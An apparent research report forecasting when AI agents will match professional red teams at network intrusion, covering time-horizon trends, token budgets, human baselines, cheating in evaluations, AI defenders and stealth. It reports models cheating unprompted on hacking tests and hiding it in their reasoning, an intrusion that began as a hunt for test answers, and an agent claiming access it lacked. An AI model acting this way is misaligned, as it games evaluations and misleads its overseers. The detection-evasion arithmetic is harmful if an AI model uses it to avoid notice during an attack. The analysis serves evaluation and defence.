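Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also struggled to forecast from this trend. In January 2026 it implied a software horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she set her median forecast at 24 hours in case growth had sped up. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March she expected more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is much closer to her first forecast, but they used harder tasks, so their result doesn't clearly show either forecast to be right or wrong.

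One network is also a small test, and choosing a milestone that models have already reached makes trends look slow. A fairer test would fix a set of targets in advance and include those models still can't complete.

### Why the forecasts were late

Faster progress can't explain most of AISI's error. The horizon would have had to double every month to go from 16 minutes to 20 hours in the about six months between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The forecast and the result differed in required reliability, token budget and type of task.

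AISI's trend is for 80% reliability, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as in the earlier example, the fitted curve would put Sonnet 4.5's 30% horizon at about 3.6 hours. That is 2.5 doublings short of 20 hours, so with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trend would reach 20 hours in September 2026. The difference in reliability would then account for about 18 of the 23 months by which the March 2028 forecast was too late. If the 50% horizon is only three times the 80% horizon, the difference would account for about 12 months.

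A forecast of the first completion requires even less reliability, because a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

But the curve probably overstates how long models take to become reliable on a single network. With the same fivefold ratio, it implies that they would take about 18 months to go from 30% to 80% on a given length of task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports that in July the strongest closed models were completing The Last Ones, a 32-step, 20-hour network, in six or seven of ten attempts. By September, GPT-6 Astra could reliably break into the harder Zero Energy network, and it would very probably have passed 80% on The Last Ones.

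The move from 30% to 80% seems to have taken about five months rather than 18, probably because a model's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Success on one network can therefore rise much faster than average success over many tasks. If models passed 80% in September 2026, the date from AISI's trend was still about 18 months too late by AISI's own standard of reliability.

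Token budgets could explain much of what remains. Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, 40 times the limit AISI used to estimate its time horizons. AISI had earlier found that performance on its simulated networks rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

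Lyptus measured the effect of token budget on horizons directly. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress on the Lyptus trend. If every fivefold increase in tokens had the same effect, a fortyfold increase would add about four doublings, or 19 months of progress on AISI's trend, which would account for the rest of the error.

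The real effect is probably smaller. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* says that Lyptus reran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so the model got a second attempt as well as more tokens. If attempts were independent and the fivefold ratio held, a second attempt alone would nearly triple the 50% horizon. In practice it would help less, because repeated attempts often end the same way. Horizons have also grown faster since February, so less of the error is due to the token budget.

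The type of task seems to have had the opposite effect, making the 20-hour network harder than a self-contained task of the same length. A model with a 50% time horizon of 10.5 hours should complete a self-contained 20-hour task about 36% of the time, again assuming the fivefold ratio. Opus 4.6 had matched GPT-5.3 Codex at the smaller budget, but it never completed The Last Ones, even with 100 million tokens.

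The way the network divides into steps helps explain this. METR tries to use tasks that are hard to split up, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The Last Ones falls between a single task of that kind and a set of separate ones, because its 32 steps average about 38 minutes each but are linked.

If each step is a separate 38-minute task and one failure ends the attempt, the model needs a 97.9% success rate per step to finish half its attempts. With the fivefold ratio, that requires a 50% horizon of about 53 hours. If the model can retry each step once, and the retries are independent, it needs a horizon of only about five hours. The same network can therefore be much harder or much easier than a single 20-hour task, depending on how well the model recovers from mistakes. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the horizon would take about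 16 months to grow from five hours to 53.

Equal increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AISI's 16-minute starting point falls within that range. If its cyber tasks follow the same pattern, a slightly better model could have given the forecast a much longer starting horizon.

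### Dates for longer attacks

The formula can also give dates for attacks as long as a professional engagement. The European minimum is three testers and 12 weeks of active attack, or 1,440 hours if each tester works 40 hours a week. The next table starts from METR's 27-hour software horizon in November 2026 and uses both the current doubling time and the older seven-month one.

| Length of task | Equivalent work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
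|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | One person for a week | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 480 hours | One person for 12 weeks | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| 1,440 hours | Three people for 12 weeks | August 2028 | March 2030 |

These dates are for completing software tasks half the time, not for reaching Level 4. Given the fivefold ratio, requiring 80% reliability would push the dates back by about eight months in the faster column and 16 months in the slower one.

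The starting horizon is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would move every date in the faster column by about four months, which matters much more for the 40-hour forecast than for the 1,440-hour one.

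A larger problem is that 1,440 hours may not be a meaningful length. Hired teams may work slowly to avoid notice, and waiting takes time without making the work harder for an AI system. Cotra also argues that most very long projects are collections of shorter ones. If that were completely true, systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. METR's current trend would reach 80 hours around May 2027 at 50% reliability, and around January 2028 at 80%. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing it cleanly may itself take months.

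AI may match professionals on real work later than these trends suggest. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. That gap equals about five doublings, or 18 to 19 months at the current pace of METR's trend, and Naam finds that it is growing. His comparison covers AI research rather than hacking, so the gap for red teams may differ.

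In one respect, METR's method suits red teaming better than it suits most jobs. METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to the project, and a hired red team is also new to its target, though it studies the target before attacking.

### Defended networks and real organisations

The formula can't represent an active defender, so it is a poor guide to Level 3. AISI says its horizon results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

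Defenders mainly make attackers fail, and an average of human times from successful attempts leaves that out. Suppose ten professionals attack a defended network. The defenders lock out eight, and the other two succeed in ten hours. If METR averaged only successful attempts, this would be a ten-hour task, and so would an undefended network on which all ten succeeded in ten hours.

One could add defenders to the curve by assuming that they divide a model's odds of success by some factor $k$. That would delay the forecast by

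$$D \times \frac{\ln k}{\beta}$$

With AISI's 4.7-month doubling time and $\beta$ at 0.6, defenders would delay the date by about five months if they halved the AI's odds of success, and by 18 months if they cut them tenfold. None of the trends above provides a value for $k$. It may also change over time, since AI may help defenders too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out this help. If defenders improved as quickly as attackers, the odds might not rise at all, even while horizons on undefended tasks kept doubling.

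For Level 4, an AI system would have to match hired teams on success rate, detections, damage and outside help, and a task's length in hours measures none of these. Forecasters also lack these figures for the hired teams, whose test reports are confidential.

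## How far do budgets, baselines and cheating distort the results?

All of these dates depend on test scores. Tight token limits lower the scores and make forecasts too late, while undetected cheating raises them and makes forecasts too early. Small samples and tests that have become too easy mostly make forecasts less certain. The largest distortion on record comes from cheating. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model broke the rules.

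An error that is the same for every model shifts the forecast dates by a fixed amount. If a test understates the ability of this year's models more than last year's, the slope of the trend is also wrong, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

### Token budgets

AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much looser limits than usual, using models released before and during November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

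As on its simulated networks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so equal gains take more and more tokens. In its example, a model that scores 5% with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

Ordinary test budgets are still far below what an attacker could afford. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged up to $20 for most hard challenges and close to $100 for a few. If only one in 20 attempts succeeded at $10 each, each success would cost $200 on average.

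Irregular suggests choosing a token limit based on this cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. When the limit is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but a model may need a higher limit to solve some tasks at all.

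A fixed budget holds back newer models more than older ones. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from mistakes, so they wasted most of any extra budget. Newer models keep making progress for longer, so the same budget cuts off more attempts that would have succeeded. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

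AISI nevertheless keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens when measuring time horizons, partly so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit.

The budget limit can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose that without it, an older model's horizon would be 1.5 times as long as measured, and the horizon of a model released a year later would be three times as long. If the measured horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's February trend, it doubles about 2.6 times in that year. The true horizon would double about 3.6 times, or once every 3.4 months. For a target ten doublings away, a forecast based on the measured trend would be 13 months too late. The factors of 1.5 and three are invented, because AISI hasn't published horizons at several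 budgets for a series of models.

Raising the limit with each new model would create the opposite problem, because part of the measured growth would come from higher spending. A forecaster who extended the trend would assume that spending could keep growing too. The best solution would be to test every model at several budgets and publish a separate trend for each budget.

AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger token budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks. So the token limit may slow AISI's hacking trend more than METR's software trend, which makes the two harder to compare.

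### Human baselines

A time horizon's accuracy depends on the human times used to calculate it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few timed attempts at those. METR has better data. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each of METR's tasks, and that METR used an expert's figure for 29% of the tasks.

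A March analysis of these times by METR (2026) suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. If the errors are independent, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

Random errors in task times tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A task labelled 20 hours might really take 10 or 40, but a test has more tasks near 10 hours than near 40, so overestimates are more common. Cotra adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. The best models then get credit for longer tasks than they have solved, which makes their 50% horizons too long.

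The same errors make 80% horizons too short. Some tasks labelled as short are actually long, and when a model fails them, it looks unreliable at easy work. METR's analysis tentatively suggests that removing the errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. The analysis is also consistent with no change, a 60% reduction in the 50% horizons or a 50% increase in the 80% horizons.

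AISI's main trend uses 80% horizons, so this fault probably makes its forecasts slightly too late. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, raising the horizons by 20% would move the forecasts just over a month earlier. The effect could be larger, because AISI uses estimates for almost two-thirds of its tasks, about twice METR's share.

METR also makes horizons too short by averaging only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for the failures would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. Combined with a 30% reduction for random errors, this would put the best models' 50% horizons between 10% below and 3% above METR's figures. The two faults therefore seem to roughly offset each other, although the corrections may overlap.

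ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This would lower the newest models' measured horizons the most, because the long tasks determine them. Growth would then look too slow, and forecast dates would be too late.

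The forecast also depends on the estimated length of the target task. If AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones is as rough as METR's estimates, the true figure could easily be from five to 80 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, an error as large as either end of that range would move the forecast date more than nine months earlier or later.

But the date depends on the ratio between the target length and the starting horizon, so an error that multiplies both by the same factor doesn't change it. If AISI's experts always estimated twice the true time, the forecast date would be the same.

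### When nothing in the test is hard enough

If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, the evaluators never observe the length at which its success rate falls to half, and they have to infer it from the shape of the curve. Let $t$ be the length of the longest tasks, $p$ the model's success rate on them, and $r$ the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon. Under METR's curve, the 50% horizon is

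$$h = t \times r^{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\ln 4}$$

The table applies this to a test whose longest tasks take 12 hours, as AISI's do.

| Success rate on 12-hour tasks | 50% horizon if $r$ is 3 | 50% horizon if $r$ is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 hours | 60 hours |
| 90% | 68 hours | 154 hours |
| 95% | 124 hours | 366 hours |
| 99% | 458 hours | 2,489 hours |

A model with a true success rate of 90% would succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 perfect runs are compatible with every horizon in the bottom three rows, from 68 to 2,489 hours. A test like this can show that a model is above a certain level, but not how far above.

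The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take at least 16 hours. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR says that a much more capable model would still stand out on these tasks, but that measurements in this range aren't robust enough to extrapolate from.

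Mythos Preview's interval isn't unusually wide. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is wider in relative terms. METR's tasks cover Opus 4.5's whole interval, but none lasts more than 30 hours, so Mythos Preview's upper limit of 55 hours depends on an assumption about how the curve continues. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

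When a model is near the limit of what a test can measure, its results on the easiest tasks can shift its measured horizon by hours. METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though it now had more successes. The original failures had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Without them, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

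METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If horizons double every 4.2 months, forecasts from METR's usual curve could therefore be up to two and a half months too early if they start from the 50% horizon, or up to four months too late if they start from the 80% horizon.

Saturation can also lead forecasters to predict too late a date if they leave out the models they can't measure well, since those are the best ones. The effect has been small in METR's data, where AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. It could grow if several generations of models in a row were too good to measure.

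Evaluators can look for harder tasks, but these may still be too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still judged it to be roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had new and harder tasks, but timing people on such tasks is slow. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, would take 4,000 hours of expert work.

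Security companies have run into the same problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the automated red teaming company Armadin, says its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He has a commercial reason to say so, but he also thinks the tests measure only the most basic abilities and are "very far away" from showing what a system could do in a real environment.

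### Small samples

AISI usually gives a model about ten attempts at a simulated network, which leaves a wide range of possible success rates.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Later version on The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
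| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

With ten attempts, a model needs nine successes before the whole interval lies above one half.

The first two intervals overlap a great deal, so the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of a jump. If the true success rate doubled from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is affordable, since 42 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would come to about $7,000.

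The jump on Zero Energy, where Sol always failed and GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded, is much more convincing. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally capable models would split three failures and 12 successes this cleanly just once in 455 times. The samples are therefore large enough to show a real difference on this network.

Scores from many tasks can also rest on less evidence than they seem to, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If a test has $n$ attempts in total, with $m$ per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between attempts at the same task, the results are worth only about

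$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. AISI's expert-level scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 105 attempts. If the correlation is 0.5, those are worth about 35 independent attempts. A score of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points instead of nine as a guide to other tasks of the same kind. The gap between the two models was less than three points.

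A few tasks can also change a model's time horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks that were publicly available, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from five research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

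Drawing a trend through the highest scores makes forecasts slightly too early when samples are small, though small samples alone don't bias forecasts in either direction. Suppose an institute tests five equally good models ten times each, and each has a 40% chance of success per attempt. The highest of the five scores will average about 58%, purely through luck. A trend drawn through such scores will therefore run slightly above the models' true abilities. The bias shrinks as evaluators make more attempts.

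### Cheating

AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal through an unintended shortcut. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating tried to cheat unprompted in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates, each based on 475 runs.

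| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are lower bounds because AISI searched the records with a language model, which may have missed some cases. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the samples are too small to rank the three OpenAI models.

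AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. This is mildly reassuring for forecasters, because a roughly constant rate of cheating would distort the slope of a trend less than a rising rate would. But more capable models may succeed more often when they try to cheat, and they may be harder to catch.

The cheating attempts probably had little effect on AISI's published scores. Sol's score would have been about 13 percentage points too high if every one of its detected attempts had succeeded, escaped notice and replaced an honest failure. But AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the published successes came from cheating.

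Occasional cheating also probably doesn't explain the results on Zero Energy. A model that cheated in one run in eight might gain one or two successes in 12 attempts, but not all 12. Cheating could explain the whole result only if the same shortcut worked every time, and someone reviewing the runs by hand would probably notice that.

METR's test of Sol shows how much more damage cheating can do to a time horizon. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

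| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than 4.5 doublings apart, or over 16 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The difference is so large because a strong model's horizon depends largely on a few long tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of those tasks.

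Each of the three treatments can bias the estimated horizon. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which may be wrong if it cheated only because that was easier. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds difficult, discarding these attempts leaves a set of tasks that is too easy and makes the horizon too long.

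METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of Sol's ability. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. When cheating spoils an independent measurement, evaluators may have to rely more on evidence from the company whose model they are testing.

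When asked, models in AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Evaluators therefore have to check the runs themselves. At METR, software and staff flag suspicious runs and several people then review them, which is one reason a full evaluation takes at least a week or two. AISI warns that such checks may become less effective as models improve. If so, more cheating will go undetected, and trends based on future tests will tend to give dates that are too early.

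Some rule-breaking is also evidence of hacking ability. The intrusion at Hugging Face began as an attempt to find the answers to a test, and scoring it as a failure would ignore what the models managed to do. But a hired red team has to stay within the scope the client agreed to. A system that reaches its objective by attacking something outside that scope would be dangerous to use, so forecasters should record such cases separately instead of adding them to the success rate.

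### Direction of each bias

The table gives the most likely effect of each fault on a forecast that takes the scores at face value. It leaves out the possibility that models remember published answers and the lack of active defenders in most tests, neither of which comes from budgets, baselines or cheating.

| Fault | Effect on measured ability | Effect on forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token limit | Too low, especially for newer models | Too late, and more so for distant targets |
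| Random errors in human times | 50% horizons too long for the best models, 80% horizons too short | Too early from 50% horizons, too late from 80% horizons |
| Leaving out people who failed | Horizons too short | Too late |
| Rough estimate of the target's length | None | Uncertain |
| No tasks that are hard enough | Known only to exceed some level | Uncertain, or too late if forecasters leave out the best models |
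| Few attempts or few tasks | Too high or too low | Uncertain, or slightly too early if the trend follows record scores |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Too early |
| Counting all cheating as failure | Too low if the model could have succeeded honestly | Too late |

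## How much do active defenders change the forecast?

The largest gap between public tests and a red team's job is that most tests don't penalise a model for being noticed, while a hired red team works in secret against staff who can lock it out. One group of researchers has run AI attackers against AI defenders, and the defenders' effect ranged from almost nothing to stopping the attack completely. Where the defence only slowed the attacker, a rough conversion gives forecast delays of two to 15 months. No public test reaches Level 3.

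### The arithmetic of staying unseen

If defenders have an independent chance $d$ of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, like the one on The Last Ones, the chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is $(1-d)^{32}$. That chance is 52% if $d$ is 2%, 19% if it is 5% and 3% if it is 10%.

These figures assume that every step works the first time. On an unwatched network, a failed attempt costs only time and tokens, so a model that keeps trying will eventually finish. On a watched network, every retry gives the defenders another chance to notice. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the model retries until it succeeds, it gets through a step unseen with probability

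$$\frac{(1-d)\,p}{1-(1-d)(1-p)}$$

The table raises this to the 32nd power.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Every attempt succeeds | 80% of attempts succeed | 50% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 45% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 13% | 4% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% | 0.2% |

With no defenders and no time limit, all nine figures would be 100%. A test without defenders that records only success therefore can't distinguish a model that gets each step right on the first try from one that needs two tries on average. At a 5% detection rate, the first model would finish undetected 19% of the time and the second only 4%.

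An intrusion may also give defenders far more than 32 chances to notice it. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions. If each action carried the same independent risk of detection, that risk would have to be less than 1 in 25,000 for the intruder to have an even chance of staying unseen.

In practice, detection rates vary between companies. If one company in 20 notices every step and the others notice nothing, the average is still 5% per step, but the attack goes unseen at 95% of companies. Defenders also have to act in time to stop an attack. If they notice 5% of steps but act in time on only two-fifths of those, they stop the attacker as often as defenders who notice 2% and always act in time.

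### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a Level 3 test. It compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders that could change passwords, block connections and isolate machines. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

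The experiments used two small simulated networks, where the attacker had an hour to collect flags, and two professional training exercises, where the measure was the number of machines it took over.

| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | One agent per machine, or one controlling all | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
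| 30 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | One agent per machine, or one controlling all | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise exercise | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise exercise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
| Military exercise | Either model | 16 of 16 machines | None |

The zeros on the 30-machine network overstate the defenders' success, because the defenders made every server unreachable. A real company that did this would also keep intruders out, but it could not do business. A fair Level 3 test should count such a shutdown as a failure by the defenders.

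The defenders also had the large advantages of knowing the network's layout and holding administrator passwords for its machines. The defending agent that controlled everything locked down all the machines on the six-machine network within minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag even without opposition. This result shows that AI can secure a weak network quickly, but it is little evidence of whether AI can find an intruder who is already inside.

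On the enterprise exercise, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out of systems. As a result, the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender, despite the faster detection.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, had Opus 4.6 imitate five state-linked hacking groups in 20 runs against AI defenders that had a 30-minute head start. The attacker succeeded in all ten runs on an enterprise network, taking over two to 12 machines each time, but failed or reached a stalemate in all ten runs on a military network. Neither the group it imitated nor the defender model changed this pattern.

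The 20 runs used only two ranges, so they are closer to two independent observations than to 20. The attackers' shorter time limit may also explain part of the difference. With no active defender, an AI attacker had needed about four hours to take over an enterprise range and about 48 hours to take over a military one. In the follow-up, it had only about five and a half hours. However, Balassone and colleagues report that the attackers on the military range had run out of workable ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end, so more time might not have helped.

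### From defence to delay

These results give a first, very rough value for $k$, the factor by which defenders divide an attacker's odds of success. By the earlier formula, defenders delay the forecast date by $D \ln k / \beta$. The estimates below use 4.7 months, AISI's doubling time, for $D$ and 0.6 for $\beta$, and treat the share of flags or machines captured as a success rate.

On the 30-machine network, the best-placed single defending agent reduced the number of flags the attacker captured from 20 to 18. That makes $k$ about 1.3 and the delay about two months. In the enterprise exercise, Opus 4.6 as defender reduced the number of machines captured from 11 of 13 to about six, which makes $k$ about 6.4 and the delay about 15 months. Where the attacker captured nothing, the data put no upper limit on $k$.

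A forecaster shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because capturing half the machines is not the same as reaching the objective half the time. The variation between networks is still informative. Defenders barely reduced the attacker's success on one network but eliminated it on another, so an average delay for "defended networks" would hide most of the important differences between them.

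None of these tests meets the Level 3 standard. The small networks had known weaknesses for the attacker to find, and no experienced human testers attacked the same networks for comparison. The attacker, Opus 4.6, is also out of date, since it never finished even The Last Ones. The Astra models might do much better, but on Zero Energy they faced only automated protection.

The Decoder reported after the May tests of Mythos Preview that AISI was already building harder evaluations with active defences. Testing the Astra models and a human team against the same live defenders would improve the forecast date for Level 3 more than another test on an undefended range.

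### Evasion scores

Sol and Astra, models from different generations, averaged 51% and 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, even though Astra more than doubled Sol's score on multi-stage scenarios.

Irregular publishes only averages for these challenges, but its other figures give a little more detail. Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once and never failed on network attack or vulnerability research, so the two tasks it never solved must both test evasion. It must also have succeeded more often than not on the remaining evasion tasks. With so few challenges, a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed.

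*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured discretion more broadly. Its 14 tasks are based on mistakes that AI agents had made during real security work. In one case, an agent leaked a key it had found into the target's logs, and the target replaced the key within hours. Eight models, including Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task five times. No model both solved the task and stayed discreet in more than 54% of its runs.

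That figure combines two abilities, so a low score can mean that a model is careless or that it couldn't solve the task. Three language models judged discretion by majority vote, and there was no live defender to test whether anyone would have noticed the intrusion. The judges also marked models down for destructive actions and for leaking information, which matter to a client but don't always reveal an intruder.

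More importantly, the instructions didn't mention stealth, because Dawson and Wood wanted to see how the models behaved by default. A red team would tell its system to stay hidden, and the scores don't show how much that would help. It might not help enough, since the agents in some of the original incidents had made such mistakes despite explicit instructions.

### Will stealth delay parity for years?

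The argument for a long delay is that models may get little feedback on stealth as they learn. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Dave Chismon of the NCSC pointing out that attackers' work has a clear measure of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated systems handle such signals well. Chismon uses this to explain why AI favours attackers, but it also suggests why stealth might lag behind other hacking skills, since an intruder usually can't see whether an analyst has opened an alert. Dawson and Wood offer a similar hypothesis, that training may reward models for solving a task without penalising the traces they leave.

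Poor judgement makes the problem worse. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude claimed access it didn't have, and people had to check its results. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes that checking as a practical barrier to fully autonomous operations. On a watched network, trying a made-up password wastes time and produces a failed login for defenders to find.

Recent attackers seem to have accepted being noticed. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that those who use agentic attack software "trade stealth for speed". The NCSC, in a post that Whitehouse (2026) quotes in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, found that these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses but can now do so more quickly, persistently and cheaply. Trading stealth for speed is the opposite of how a red team works, although it may reflect what criminals need more than what the models can do.

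One argument for a shorter delay is that many organisations watch their networks poorly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that large organisations can pay skilled staff to watch around the clock, while smaller ones can't afford large teams. If a firm's security staff work office hours, nobody watches the network for about 63 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. The two Astra models' median runs on Zero Energy took 15.4 and 42.6 hours, so either would fit into that weekend.

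An attacker with many targets can also tolerate getting caught. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents attacking thousands of targets need only small success rates to be profitable. If an attack cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and went undetected 3% of the time, each undetected success would cost about $5,600.

Both points are good reasons to worry about AI attacks, but they aren't much reason to expect Level 4 sooner. The organisations that hire red teams are mostly the ones that can afford to monitor their networks at night. A red team also has only one client, whose staff will be looking for another attack once they notice the first. If they respond within an hour, they have time to interrupt an attack that takes 15 hours.

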